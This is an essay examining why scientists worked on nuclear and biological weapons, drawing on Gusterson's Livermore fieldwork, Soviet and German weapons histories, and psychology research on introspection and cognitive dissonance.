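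Many designers told Gusterson they found weapons physics intoxicating. They loved working out how to get a bigger explosion from less plutonium, or how to reshape a warhead's inner parts. This can hardly explain why they came, because the inside of a warhead is secret. As graduate students, they could have known about the laboratory's lasers and computers but not how interesting warheads were, so their fascination with the weapon itself must mostly have developed after they arrived.

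One designer, whom Gusterson called Sylvia, fits neither explanation. She was a Japanese-American physicist whose aunt had witnessed the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. She said the interesting work was a consideration, but she thought she had come because she was afraid of big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on.

### Learning to believe in deterrence

Most of the designers believed in deterrence, the idea that nuclear weapons keep the peace because no country dares to attack one that could destroy it. They were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons they designed. Gusterson argues that they learned much of this at the laboratory. In another passage that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces, he writes that the laboratory turned newcomers into weapons scientists by shaping their beliefs, vocabulary, fears and pleasures.

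Much of this teaching was informal. Designers called what they were building a device, never a bomb, and secrecy kept them from discussing it at home. One after another, they told Gusterson he was lucky to be talking to them because, unlike their colleagues, they thought about the ethics of their work. He concluded that people did think about ethics but had nowhere to discuss it together. A newcomer with doubts would therefore rarely have heard colleagues express their own.

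Gusterson's own experience is some of the best evidence for his argument. He arrived with bad dreams about nuclear war, and he told Dreifus that he lost them as he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb. The laboratory was not paying him and he had no weapons career to protect, so living among the scientists was apparently enough to change what he feared, though he remained a critic of the arms race.

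Not every designer learned on the job to believe that nuclear weapons save lives. One had protested against the Vietnam War and finished graduate school when physics jobs were scarce. He reasoned that conventional weapons actually killed people, while nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. If he remembered correctly, he held this view before he started work, but he formed it when he had few other options and needed a way to justify the job.

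A defender of the designers can reply that a belief acquired at work may still be sincere, and even true. A nurse might take a hospital job for the salary, come to believe in the hospital's work, and resign if she lost that belief. Similarly, a designer who came for the lasers might have left if he had decided that his weapons made war more likely. Belief in deterrence would then be a reason he stayed, even though it had nothing to do with why he joined. The designers also defended deterrence by pointing out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon against an enemy since 1945.

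This is a good reply, and the belief can't be called a mere excuse just because of where it came from. But it was hard to test, because every year without a nuclear war seemed to confirm it, whether or not the weapons had prevented one. The designers also trusted only certain countries with deterrence, since they thought others, such as Iran and North Korea, were not stable or rational enough to have the bomb.

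Gusterson also could not easily tell whether scientists learned their views at the laboratory or stayed because they already held them. People who found the work intolerable probably never applied, or left as King did, so those who remained would have agreed with one another even if working there had not changed their views. Psychologists' experiments on attitude change are better suited to separating the two effects.

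His fieldwork shows that a weapons laboratory could recruit capable physicists who weren't motivated mainly by the enemy. It can't establish what share of all weapons scientists were like that, since Los Alamos differed from Livermore even in its politics. Livermore in the 1980s was also an established employer offering long careers, so its recruits faced a different choice from people who joined an emergency project in 1943.

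### Tests and standing

Other plants manufactured the weapons, so the laboratory's main product was nuclear tests. Designers competed to propose new ideas, and Pentagon review committees chose a few to test. A leading designer then spent about eighteen months preparing, working seventy or eighty hours a week towards the end. At the Nevada test site, workers lowered the device down a deep hole with instruments to measure the explosion in the fraction of a second before it destroyed them. In a control room, the designers watched needles flicker. A huge crater usually appeared within hours. By the late 1980s, a test could cost $50 million, and the United States conducted about eighteen a year.

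A new designer worked as an apprentice until he got a test of his own. He predicted the strength of the explosion, and the result showed whether he had understood the physics. Gusterson wrote in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* that "people were tested as much as weapons" at Livermore, and that the tests regulated the social hierarchy there.

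A successful test satisfied a designer's curiosity and raised his standing, and the months of preparation brought him closer to his team. We therefore can't tell from his devotion to testing which of these he cared about most. Gusterson offered several interpretations of this devotion, including a sense of transcendent power and a need to feel in control of the bomb, but he also thought that scientists simply like doing experiments.

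A designer's standing at Livermore counted for much less elsewhere. Designers who left might not be able to show an employer everything they had done, and Gusterson told MIT News that they had "mortgaged their careers to American national defense". Each successful test gave a designer more to lose by leaving, so a long career at Livermore is weak evidence that he was still fascinated by the problem or afraid of the enemy.

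### Peter Hagelstein and the X-ray laser

William Broad, a reporter for The New York Times, visited the laboratory a few years before Gusterson moved to Livermore. He wrote about a group of young physicists and engineers working on weapons for President Reagan's missile defence programme, known as Star Wars. Broad (1984) reported that they worked late into the night, six and seven days a week, and dreamed of ending the nuclear arms race. According to Interview magazine, he spent a week with them, and the place reminded him of a college dormitory. He found them excited and sometimes arrogant.

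Their main project was a laser that would fire X-rays at enemy missiles. A nuclear bomb exploding in orbit would supply the energy. Lasers around the bomb would direct X-rays at the missiles in the instant before the explosion destroyed the lasers. Ramos, whom Gusterson had debated, worked on the project. In a later memoir, he recalled a wonderful afternoon when he took Edward Teller to see the crater from one of the tests, and called it a very exciting time.

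Peter Hagelstein, who made the X-ray laser seem possible, arrived from MIT as a 20-year-old student. He wanted to build a laboratory X-ray laser rather than a weapon, so that doctors could see structures and molecules inside cells. *Star Warriors* (Broad, 1985) says Hagelstein hoped to win the Nobel Prize with it.

The medical laser and the weapon shared much of their physics. In 1979, according to Time, he began developing a computer program that helped design X-ray lasers. While doing this, he invented a much more powerful kind that a nuclear bomb could drive efficiently. He could therefore become a weapons designer without changing his field or employer, and perhaps without deciding to become one. His work won the Department of Energy's top award in 1984.

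Hagelstein resigned two years later, at 32, to teach and do non-military research at MIT. He sold his house, telephoned the laboratory to say he had the flu, and went into hiding, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*. He refused to explain why he had resigned. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits* (1986), colleagues at MIT said that he disliked Livermore's management style, was troubled about weapons research and wanted to return to a university. One of them, Richard Adler, thought Hagelstein had overcome his worries about weapons. Steve Maxon, a physicist on the laser programme, doubted that morality had much to do with the resignation and said Hagelstein was interested in both the laboratory work and the underground tests.

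Maxon had a reason to play down moral objections to his programme, and the MIT colleagues may have been too quick to assume a moral motive. We can't tell from their statements why Hagelstein left. But when he did, the Soviet Union was still a rival and the weapon was unfinished, so neither the threat nor the technical problem was enough to keep him there. He also moved to a post where he could do research without designing weapons, which is what we would expect if he had wanted the laser from the start and only tolerated the bomb.

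Some of the young designers did fear the Soviet Union. Rod Hyde was "as anti-Soviet as they come", according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel. Yet he told Broad that he wanted more than anything to get the human race into space. Hyde could easily have cited the Soviet threat first, so his answer is some evidence that space mattered more to him.

### After the Soviet Union

The United States held its last nuclear test in 1992, less than a year after the Soviet Union broke up, and weapons designers lost their central experiment soon after losing their enemy. Physicists were also having trouble finding jobs, unlike in 1945, so staying at Livermore in the early 1990s is even weaker evidence of motive than staying at Los Alamos after the war.

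*Learning to Live Without the Bomb* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that money for nuclear weapons research had fallen by a quarter, though a note with the article said weapons spending at the laboratories had stayed level. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the engineering laboratory in New Mexico, still employed about 24,000 people. Their total spending was near its Cold War peak, but much of it went to cleaning up nuclear waste. The country had at most 80 experienced hydrogen bomb designers, many of them retired, and Livermore may have had fewer than 20.

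Tom Thomson, who had helped create 25 weapons at Livermore, saw no credible nuclear threat for at least the next decade and could not think of a target for anything in the American stockpile. He saw no need to build new weapons, but he wanted an active research programme and talked wistfully about small weapons that could destroy an aircraft carrier. Livermore wanted to build a giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, which critics called an expensive sandbox for people like him. Thomson replied that "kids can learn a lot in a sandbox."

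Thomson is unusually good evidence for technical fascination because he himself denied the threat, when he could easily have defended his work by citing a new enemy. He did have a job to protect, and one could still argue for keeping designers in practice in case a new enemy appeared.

After 20 years as a weapons physicist at Livermore, George Craig was ordered to find a project that did not involve nuclear weapons or leave. He was trying hard to get into biomedicine. The director of the laboratory's Human Genome Center said he had been inundated in the past year by weapons people and engineers who wanted to work with him. Many of them evidently cared more about keeping a scientific job than about designing bombs, though the cuts had forced some of them to look for other work.

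Gusterson told Dreifus that after testing stopped, the designers talked a lot about being thrown away. One put a sign on his office door saying "Will work for food". If they had been motivated mainly by fear of the Soviet Union, they should have felt some relief that the danger had passed. They may have, but Gusterson might not have mentioned it because he was asked about the tests, not the Soviet collapse. The distress he described could have come from losing absorbing work or from losing a secure career.

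### The bargain over testing

In the late 1980s the laboratory's managers insisted that they could not be sure ageing weapons would work unless they tested them. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, publicly disagreed, arguing in a report for Congress that experienced designers could keep the stockpile reliable by remanufacturing old weapons.

On 17 and 18 May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had the laboratory directors argue their case for more tests against Kidder and two other physicists who wanted a ban. Gusterson later interviewed ten people who were there. Their accounts differed, but all agreed that the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one of them offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as before. (Gusterson told Caldicott that they had wanted more money than before.)

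The result was the Stockpile Stewardship program, which paid for the National Ignition Facility, new X-ray machines and some of the world's most powerful computers. Its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion. Part of that increase was inflation, but Gusterson says the country now spends more on nuclear weapons research and development, even in constant dollars, than it did on average during the Cold War.

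The managers had cited the ageing of the weapons as a reason why tests were essential, and later cited it as a reason to fund simulations instead. They may have believed both arguments. Simulation did improve, and it gave them a way to train new designers. But the change also rescued the laboratories when a White House team was asking whether they were still needed. Jeremy Stone, a critic of nuclear policy, described the programme as what the laboratories got in return for not opposing a test ban.

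Not all the staff wanted what their managers wanted. Kidder had opposed further testing all along, and he later criticised the expensive programme that replaced it. Gusterson told MIT News that the test ban had split Livermore by generation. Older scientists thought they had to explode bombs to be sure of them, while younger ones were more willing to trust simulation. Each group favoured the method its own standing depended on, or would come to depend on, so we can't easily separate their judgment from their interests.

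Kim Budil's career gives a cleaner comparison. She finished her postgraduate research at Livermore in the mid-1990s and did not consider working there, because budgets were falling and even the laser experiments seemed at risk. By 1997 the stewardship money had arrived, though no new enemy had appeared, and she was a staff physicist on the National Ignition Facility. "The chances of doing cutting-edge science are immense," she said in the Christian Science Monitor's *Ending Brain Drain at US Bomb Labs*. In the same article Kent Johnson, a senior manager in the weapons division, blamed the earlier departures on funding cuts and a lost sense of purpose. He traced that loss to the end of weapons production and testing and did not mention the Soviet Union.

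The laboratories later recruited a new generation of designers who had never seen one of their own bombs explode. *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (Gusterson, 2005) uses their field as an example of how a science can wither. In the 2000s Livermore won a competition to design a new, extremely reliable warhead, which Gusterson told Caldicott was partly meant to give the younger designers something to do. Congress cancelled the warhead and refused even the $10 million the laboratories wanted for computer studies.

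## Weapons scientists in the Soviet Union and Germany

American weapons scientists could resign, even if they lost something by it. Soviet physicists after 1945 answered to Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, and their rival, the United States, had already built the atomic bomb and used it twice. Fear of the United States should have kept them at work, if fear of a rival ever does, but fear of Beria would have kept them there too. Their staying is therefore even weaker evidence of motive than it was for the scientists at Los Alamos.

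### The Soviet bomb under Beria

David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, met several of the leading Soviet physicists once the country began to open up in the late 1980s. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he said that Igor Kurchatov was reluctant to lead the Soviet bomb project when the government chose him during the war. Kurchatov had been protecting submarines against mines. He doubted that anyone could finish a bomb before the war ended, and he wanted to do something useful sooner. In the United States, Isidor Rabi stayed with radar for much the same reason, so in both countries fear of Germany could lead a physicist to choose other war work over the bomb.

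Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the Soviet Union's highest priority. According to Holloway, the physicists did not have the kind of moral debate that some of the Americans had. They felt that the real responsibility lay with the United States, which had built the bomb first and used it. A physicist could ease his conscience with this argument whether he worked out of fear, curiosity or obedience, so we can't infer much about his motive from it.

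Scientists could decline the work privately, Holloway said, but giving their reasons in public would have been dangerous. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of two physicists on the committee in charge of the project, came close to doing so. In late 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score, and he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. Kapitsa withdrew from the committee and lost his institute the next year, but he survived. His letter complained about bad management, so he is not a clear example of a scientist who refused on moral grounds.

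The scientists who stayed told a story that Beria had drawn up a list before the first test, with a punishment for each of them if the bomb failed. When it worked, he supposedly crossed out "execution" and wrote in "Hero of Socialist Labour". Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position. They also had a comfortable life to lose. A review of Holloway's book in The Independent describes them as pampered, with every available luxury while they worked.

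### How Sakharov ranked his motives

Andrei Sakharov became the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later the country's best-known dissident. He turned down the atomic bomb project in 1946 and again in 1947 because he did not want to leave fundamental physics or his teacher, Igor Tamm, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. In June 1948 the government assigned Tamm to study the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov joined his group. In his *Memoirs*, quoted in sakharov.space's *Cold War. Hydrogen Bomb*, Sakharov wrote that this time he "was no longer given a choice".

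Sakharov wrote that nobody had asked whether he wanted to take part, but that the concentration and energy he brought to the task were his own. He tried to explain them in a passage reproduced in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*. One reason, "though not the main one", was the opportunity to do superb physics, working on the reaction that powers the stars. But he could easily have found another problem in theoretical physics to amuse himself with. An inner certainty that the work was indispensable mattered most to him and, he thought, to Tamm and the others. He believed that the Soviet Union had to match the United States to keep the peace after a devastating war.

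This ranking is believable partly because it did not help Sakharov's reputation. He wrote his memoirs late in life, after winning the Nobel Peace Prize, and they came out in 1990, the year after his death. In them he said that he had believed in the cause and had assumed Stalin shared it, though he could have said that he was forced to work, or that he was young and in love with physics.

Sakharov's two refusals to join the project are harder to reconcile with this explanation. In 1946 and 1947 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet he preferred to work on particle physics. Perhaps he thought the project could manage without him, but his certainty may also have grown after he joined. He suspected something similar himself, writing that because he had already given so much to the cause, he was unwittingly creating "an illusory world" to justify himself, as anyone would probably have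 done in his place. The designers Gusterson met at Livermore also seem to have acquired much of their belief in deterrence at work, although nobody had conscripted them.

A belief that Sakharov formed late could still have driven him afterwards. The state could make him work but could not order him to have an original idea, and he soon proposed a new design in which layers of fusion fuel alternated with uranium around an atomic bomb. Either conviction or delight in the problem would explain that. His later conduct helps more in telling the two motives apart. In the late 1950s he calculated how many people the radioactive fallout from each test would eventually kill, and in 1962 he tried to stop the second of two tests of very similar bombs. He appealed to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and angered his colleagues. When the second bomb went off, he put his head down on his desk and wept.

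Sakharov objected to a test that would cost lives without making the country any safer, as we would expect if security came first for him. A man who mainly wanted to see his devices work would have had little reason to object. Sakharov kept working, partly because he hoped to influence weapons policy from the inside, until the authorities removed him from secret work in July 1968 (sakharov.space). Because they dismissed him, we don't know what would have made him leave.

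### Alibek and the American programme that did not exist

Unlike Soviet bomb designers, whose rival was real, Soviet biological weapons scientists worked against an American programme that had ended. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it through an agency called Biopreparat, which posed as a pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former second-in-command, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that more than 60,000 people worked on the programme by the late 1980s.

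Alibek traces this expansion to Yury Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist who in 1972 asked the Ministry of Defence to pay for genetic research aimed at new weapons. Soviet genetics had still not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had condemned it as bourgeois with Stalin's support. The generals distrusted weapons that nobody could see, but they could not bear to be behind the West in anything. The New York Review of Books describes Ovchinnikov as an outstanding scientist and a shrewd opportunist, who obtained the equivalent of about $100 million for a new institute. If that is right, he used the rivalry with the West to get money for his science. However, Alibek saw him only once, at a large meeting, so his account of Ovchinnikov's reasons is second-hand.

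Alibek's interest began in 1973 at a medical institute in Siberia, where he was a cadet. A professor asked him to write about an outbreak of tularemia, a bacterial disease, among the troops near Stalingrad in 1942. Alibek concluded the Soviet army had sprayed tularemia on the Germans. The professor told him to forget the idea, but it fascinated him, and he began to read everything he could find on epidemiology. Two years later a recruiter from Moscow spoke to him for less than ten minutes about secret work in "biological defense". Alibek assumed the recruiter was not telling him the whole truth, but he was too flattered to care.

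At Alibek's first posting, a KGB officer told him that the Americans had also signed the convention but were lying. Alibek sincerely agreed. The conversation lasted five minutes, and he says no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

About four months later he tried to leave by asking his father, a wounded war veteran, to write to the defence minister and request a posting closer to home for his son. The minister replied that the country could not spare him. Alibek felt trapped, and soon afterwards rather proud. He had believed all along that the Americans had a programme of their own, so this belief was not enough to make him want to stay. He enjoyed the laboratory work but could not reconcile that pleasure with the purpose of the work. He then had some success and was promoted. One of his early achievements was a better way to grow the bacteria that cause brucellosis,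 a disease his father had suffered from for years.

By 1988 he was the youngest first deputy chief in Biopreparat's history, with a salary as large as a government minister's. In December 1991 he went to the United States with a Soviet delegation to inspect four sites. General Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, had told a member of the group to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons, whatever they saw.

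At Fort Detrick, once the centre of the American programme, the laboratory working on vaccines had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet Union had two thousand. A colonel tasted the grey powder in a suspicious round building and found that it was road salt. The doors at the Dugway test site in Utah were rusty, and in an old weapons plant in Arkansas, Alibek found a notebook on the dusty floor with entries from 1973. By then he was convinced that the American programme was over. After Alibek got home, Kalinin added a summary to the delegation's report, in which he said its observations proved the opposite. Alibek resigned from the army on 13 January 1992 and from Biopreparat soon after. Later that year he fled to the United States with his family.

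Alibek's case looks like the best evidence anywhere that fear of a rival kept weapons scientists at work. He learned that the rival programme did not exist, and he left within weeks. The Independent reports that he attributed his change of heart to something that happened on the visit. But this is also the story an American audience would most like to hear from a defector, and Alibek went on to earn his living in biological defence.

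The dates in his memoir support it less well. Before the trip he had already lobbied hard to close the programme, and by his own account he had been fighting with Kalinin for about two years. During the failed coup of August 1991, when hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, he handed in letters of resignation and said he would go if the plotters won. He had also dismissed the American programme for some time, until a briefing shortly before the trip, with satellite photographs of supposed weapons containers, made him wonder whether Kalinin had been right. So the visit removed a doubt that was a few weeks old. For a while before that, he had worked at Biopreparat, and lied to foreign inspectors on its behalf, without much fear of American biological weapons.

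The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks Alibek realised the Soviet programme could no longer be kept secret after British and American inspectors found clear evidence of it in January 1991. He also had other reasons to leave. The Soviet Union was breaking up when the delegation landed in Washington, and Gorbachev resigned on the day it returned. Alibek, a Kazakh, had suddenly become a foreigner in Russia. A senior Russian scientist earned about $100 a month. During the visit, Alibek asked an American official, half in jest, whether somebody with his experience could find a job in America. He left Biopreparat for a Kazakh bank at a time when former officials were getting rich.

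One episode is hard to explain by self-interest. In June 1992 officials at the Kazakh defence ministry offered to make him a major general if he would run a "medical-biological directorate", which he took to mean weapons work. He refused and reminded them of the 1972 convention. We have only his word for the meeting, and he was already doing well in business. But if his account is accurate, rank and a secure career in his homeland were no longer enough to bring him back to the work. His refusal is consistent with his having turned against biological weapons, though it doesn't show how much the American visit influenced him.

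His colleagues on the trip saw the same dust and rust, but several of the military men still believed in the threat, and one of them climbed a water tower in Arkansas to check what it was. Lev Sandakchiev, who directed a large virus institute in Siberia, said at Dugway that the Americans were doing nothing there. He no longer believed in the threat, but he stayed in charge of his institute for years afterwards. With American money, the institute turned to diagnostic kits and other civilian products.

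Alibek later came to believe that the most senior Soviet officials had known there was no serious American programme, and had pretended otherwise to give the scientists a sense of urgency. He infers this from the quality of Soviet intelligence and cites no document. If he is right, the officials at least thought that the scientists would work better if they believed they had a rival.

### What the German physicists told one another

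German physicists, by contrast, had to explain why they had not built a bomb. After the war the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. They included Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project; Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission; and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague and friend. The British government released the transcripts in 1992.

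On the evening of 6 August 1945 the group heard on the BBC that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Heisenberg did not believe it until the nine o'clock news. That night Weizsäcker suggested that their own bomb project had failed because the physicists had not wanted it to succeed, "on principle". Hahn said he did not believe that, but was thankful for the failure. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, told a colleague that Weizsäcker's explanation was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them.

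Two days later all ten signed a statement for the British. In it they said that a bomb had not seemed feasible with Germany's resources, so they had concentrated on a reactor. They did not claim to have held back for moral reasons. The journalist Robert Jungk brought that claim to the public in the 1950s with his book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*.

Jungk's book annoyed Max von Laue, who had been at Farm Hall but had taken no real part in the uranium project. In April 1959 he wrote about it to Paul Rosbaud, the chemist who had spied for the British. He recalled that the detained physicists had worked out over meals a version of events in which they had not really wanted the bomb, either because they could not have finished it during the war or because they simply did not want it. Weizsäcker led these discussions, von Laue wrote, and Heisenberg was mostly silent. Von Laue had not heard anyone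 mention an ethical point of view.

Von Laue had less to defend than the others, but he was remembering conversations from fourteen years before. His last remark is hard to reconcile with the recording of Weizsäcker talking about principle, unless von Laue was out of the room or did not count this as ethics. The transcripts do support his main point. Weizsäcker offered his explanation within hours of the news, colleagues who had done the same work rejected it to his face or behind his back, and a form of it survived anyway. It was attractive to men in their position because it excused both their apparent failure at physics and their work for Hitler, and it could have survived without anyone lying. We have no such recordings from Los Alamos, and the physicists who explained themselves in the 1980s had had forty years to settle on their explanations.

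Historians disagree about whether the German version is partly true. Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew how to build a bomb and hid this from the government. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, thinks that whether the physicists tried depends on the meaning of "try", because the state never made the industrial effort but the scientists did what they could with the materials they had. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, sharply disagree with Walker's claim about the scientists. They argue that the Germans never understood how a bomb would work and that nobody asked them to find out, so no bomb programme ever started. They put the project's wartime budget at about 10 million marks, one two-hundredth of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket.

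Holloway mentions a position in between, that Heisenberg was not eager for a bomb and so never tried to work out what one would need. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked him in 1942 how much money he wanted, he named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious. Events at Farm Hall give this view some support. Heisenberg's first estimates of the uranium needed were confused, but on 14 August he gave the others a lecture that explained the bomb fairly well. Knowing by then that a bomb worked was a great advantage, but if he could get that far in about a week, he had probably not tried very hard before. He could hardly have been hiding a design that he had not yet worked out.

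Curiosity was enough to lead Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton in Leningrad to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. They were studying chain reactions out of interest, and they arrived at a figure of about ten kilograms before Germany invaded, with no bomb project to work for. The Soviet Union built the bomb itself only after Hiroshima. Elsewhere, having a rival seems to have mattered even for the calculation. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who showed in 1940 that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium, were refugees from Hitler, while the Germans, who did not think the problem through, were confident that nobody was ahead of them.

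### Threat, coercion and exit cost

| | Soviet nuclear weapons | Soviet biological weapons | German uranium project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival threat | Real, and armed from the start | Imaginary, but many of the staff believed in it | Hardly felt, since the physicists thought they were ahead |
| Coercion | The state could assign people; some refused quietly | The army would not release officers it wanted | Nobody ordered the physicists to build a bomb |
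| Exit cost | A post and privileges, and perhaps liberty | Rank and income, then surveillance | For younger men, possible service at the front |

Leaving the biological programme could be very dangerous. Markin, a civilian engineer and an expert in disguising the waste from the germ factories, retired to the collective farm where his mother lived. The local KGB commander complained that he now had another person to watch. Some time later Markin went swimming after drinking and never came back, and Alibek's superior passed on the news with glee. The New York Review of Books retells this from Alibek's book, and nobody has shown that it was murder, but the story alone could have been enough to deter a colleague from retiring early.

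Scientists' motives are easier to see once leaving becomes less dangerous, which happened in the Soviet nuclear project in 1953. Stalin died in March, and by the end of the year his successors had executed Beria. Lev Landau, perhaps the most gifted theorist in the country, had spent a year in prison before the war and had done calculations for the bomb. His student Isaak Khalatnikov recalled that when Stalin died, Landau said he was no longer afraid of him and would do no more of this work. Landau then stopped, so coercion had kept him at work, and neither the American bomb nor interest in the problem was enough to replace it. Tamm returned to his institute in Moscow after the test of August 1953. Sakharov, who had once refused to leave that institute, continued working on weapons for another fifteen years, and fear of Beria can explain at most the first few months.

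## Experiments and labour-market studies of motive

Psychologists can test motives on a small scale by changing one circumstance for half the people in an experiment and comparing what they do with the reasons they give. Economists can compare the offers that several employers make to the same scientist. Historians cannot rerun Landau's career with Stalin still alive to see whether he would have kept working on the bomb. None of the psychologists' or economists' research involved war, secrecy or mass killing, and many of the choices in the experiments were trivial. But the psychologists knew what had influenced people's choices, which no historian of Los Alamos does.

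### Whether people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They thought that people asked a question such as "Why did you take that job?" pick whatever seems a plausible cause of such behaviour, and that doing so feels like introspection.

In one of their own studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers suggested that it had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

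Nisbett and Wilson also cited a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, and all of them credited that hint instead.

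A physicist with several reasons to go to Los Alamos was in a similar position. Robert Wilson knew that he wanted the Allies to have the bomb first and that his project at Princeton was closing, but he would not necessarily have known which reason made him go.

People explain their own judgments more accurately when the true cause is also the obvious one. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, then said how much each detail had influenced them. For intelligence, their answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the details' real effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the other three qualities, the correlations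 were between −0.31 and 0.14, hardly better than chance.

People who had not read the file guessed how such details would affect a reader. They were about as accurate as the readers, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

By this standard, a physicist who says he joined because of the Germans has given little evidence of self-knowledge, since anyone could have guessed that reason in 1943. Robert Christy said he wanted to escape teaching twelve hours a week, which is harder to guess, so his answer more probably came from private knowledge. He could still have been wrong about how much that wish influenced him.

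Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some people may also have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report. A reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people usually know their own plans and emotions better than an observer does.

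Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

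Participants noticed the switch at once in 13 per cent of 354 trials, and in no more than 26 per cent when switches they mentioned later are included. In most of the other trials, they defended a choice they had not made, with as much detail, emotion and confidence as when they explained a real one. Some praised features that only the wrong face had. But a few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph was solemn, so participants sometimes still gave their real reason after the switch.

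*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar effect with jam and tea instead of faces. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The jam experiment is a poor model for the decision to leave home and build a bomb, because people think about such a serious decision for days, discuss it with their families and sometimes write down their reasons. They should then be better able to report those reasons. The experiment with faces gives this some support, because participants noticed more switches when they could look at the photographs for as long as they liked. The experiments therefore give us little reason to doubt that Hans Bethe had the moral objections to the hydrogen bomb that he discussed with friends in 1949.

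But careful thought may help people list their reasons more than it helps them weigh those reasons. Nisbett and Wilson discuss research on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who make serious judgments for a living. Researchers asked these experts how much they relied on each piece of information, then compared their answers with the weights inferred from their decisions. The two agreed to some extent, but there were serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement to rules the experts had learned in training. Physicists had no such rules for weighing curiosity against fear. People seem to be much worse at judging whether fear changed their decision than at remembering whether they were afraid.

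Motives are harder to establish from accounts given long after a decision. Most participants in these experiments explained themselves within minutes, while many Manhattan Project scientists gave their best-known interviews about forty years later. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, as people forgot the circumstances of a decision and filled the gaps with the usual reasons for such decisions.

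### From doing the work to believing in it

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs, or of acting against what one believes. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people try to relieve it, often by changing a belief to fit what they have already done. This could explain how someone might take a job at a weapons laboratory to work on lasers and come to believe that the weapons were necessary, as many Livermore designers seem to have done.

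Festinger and James Carlsmith published the classic experiment in 1959. Students did very dull tasks, then the researchers paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who received one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who received twenty did. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that twenty dollars was enough reason to lie, and that the students who got only one dollar reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said.

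If this is right, scientists should feel the most pressure to believe in their work when they have chosen it freely and have no strong outside reason to do it. The danger from Germany was such a reason in 1943. Once it had gone, the people still at Los Alamos had a greater need for a new belief, and the meeting at which Wilson's colleagues settled on the United Nations fits this rather well. A Soviet physicist under Beria should have felt little of this pressure, because he could tell himself that he had no choice.

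Andrei Sakharov fits the theory poorly, because he believed strongly in work that the state had assigned to him. Perhaps he felt responsible for the extra effort he chose to make.

Later researchers usually varied how free people felt instead of how much they were paid. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this version with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. One group was reminded that they were free to choose, then wrote an essay against their own opinion. A second group was simply told to write such an essay, and a third wrote about something neutral. According to the theory, the people who felt free should have changed their opinions more than those who were told to write. The researchers found no significant difference between these two groups, though people who had argued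 against their own opinion did move towards the position in their essay, compared with those who wrote the neutral one.

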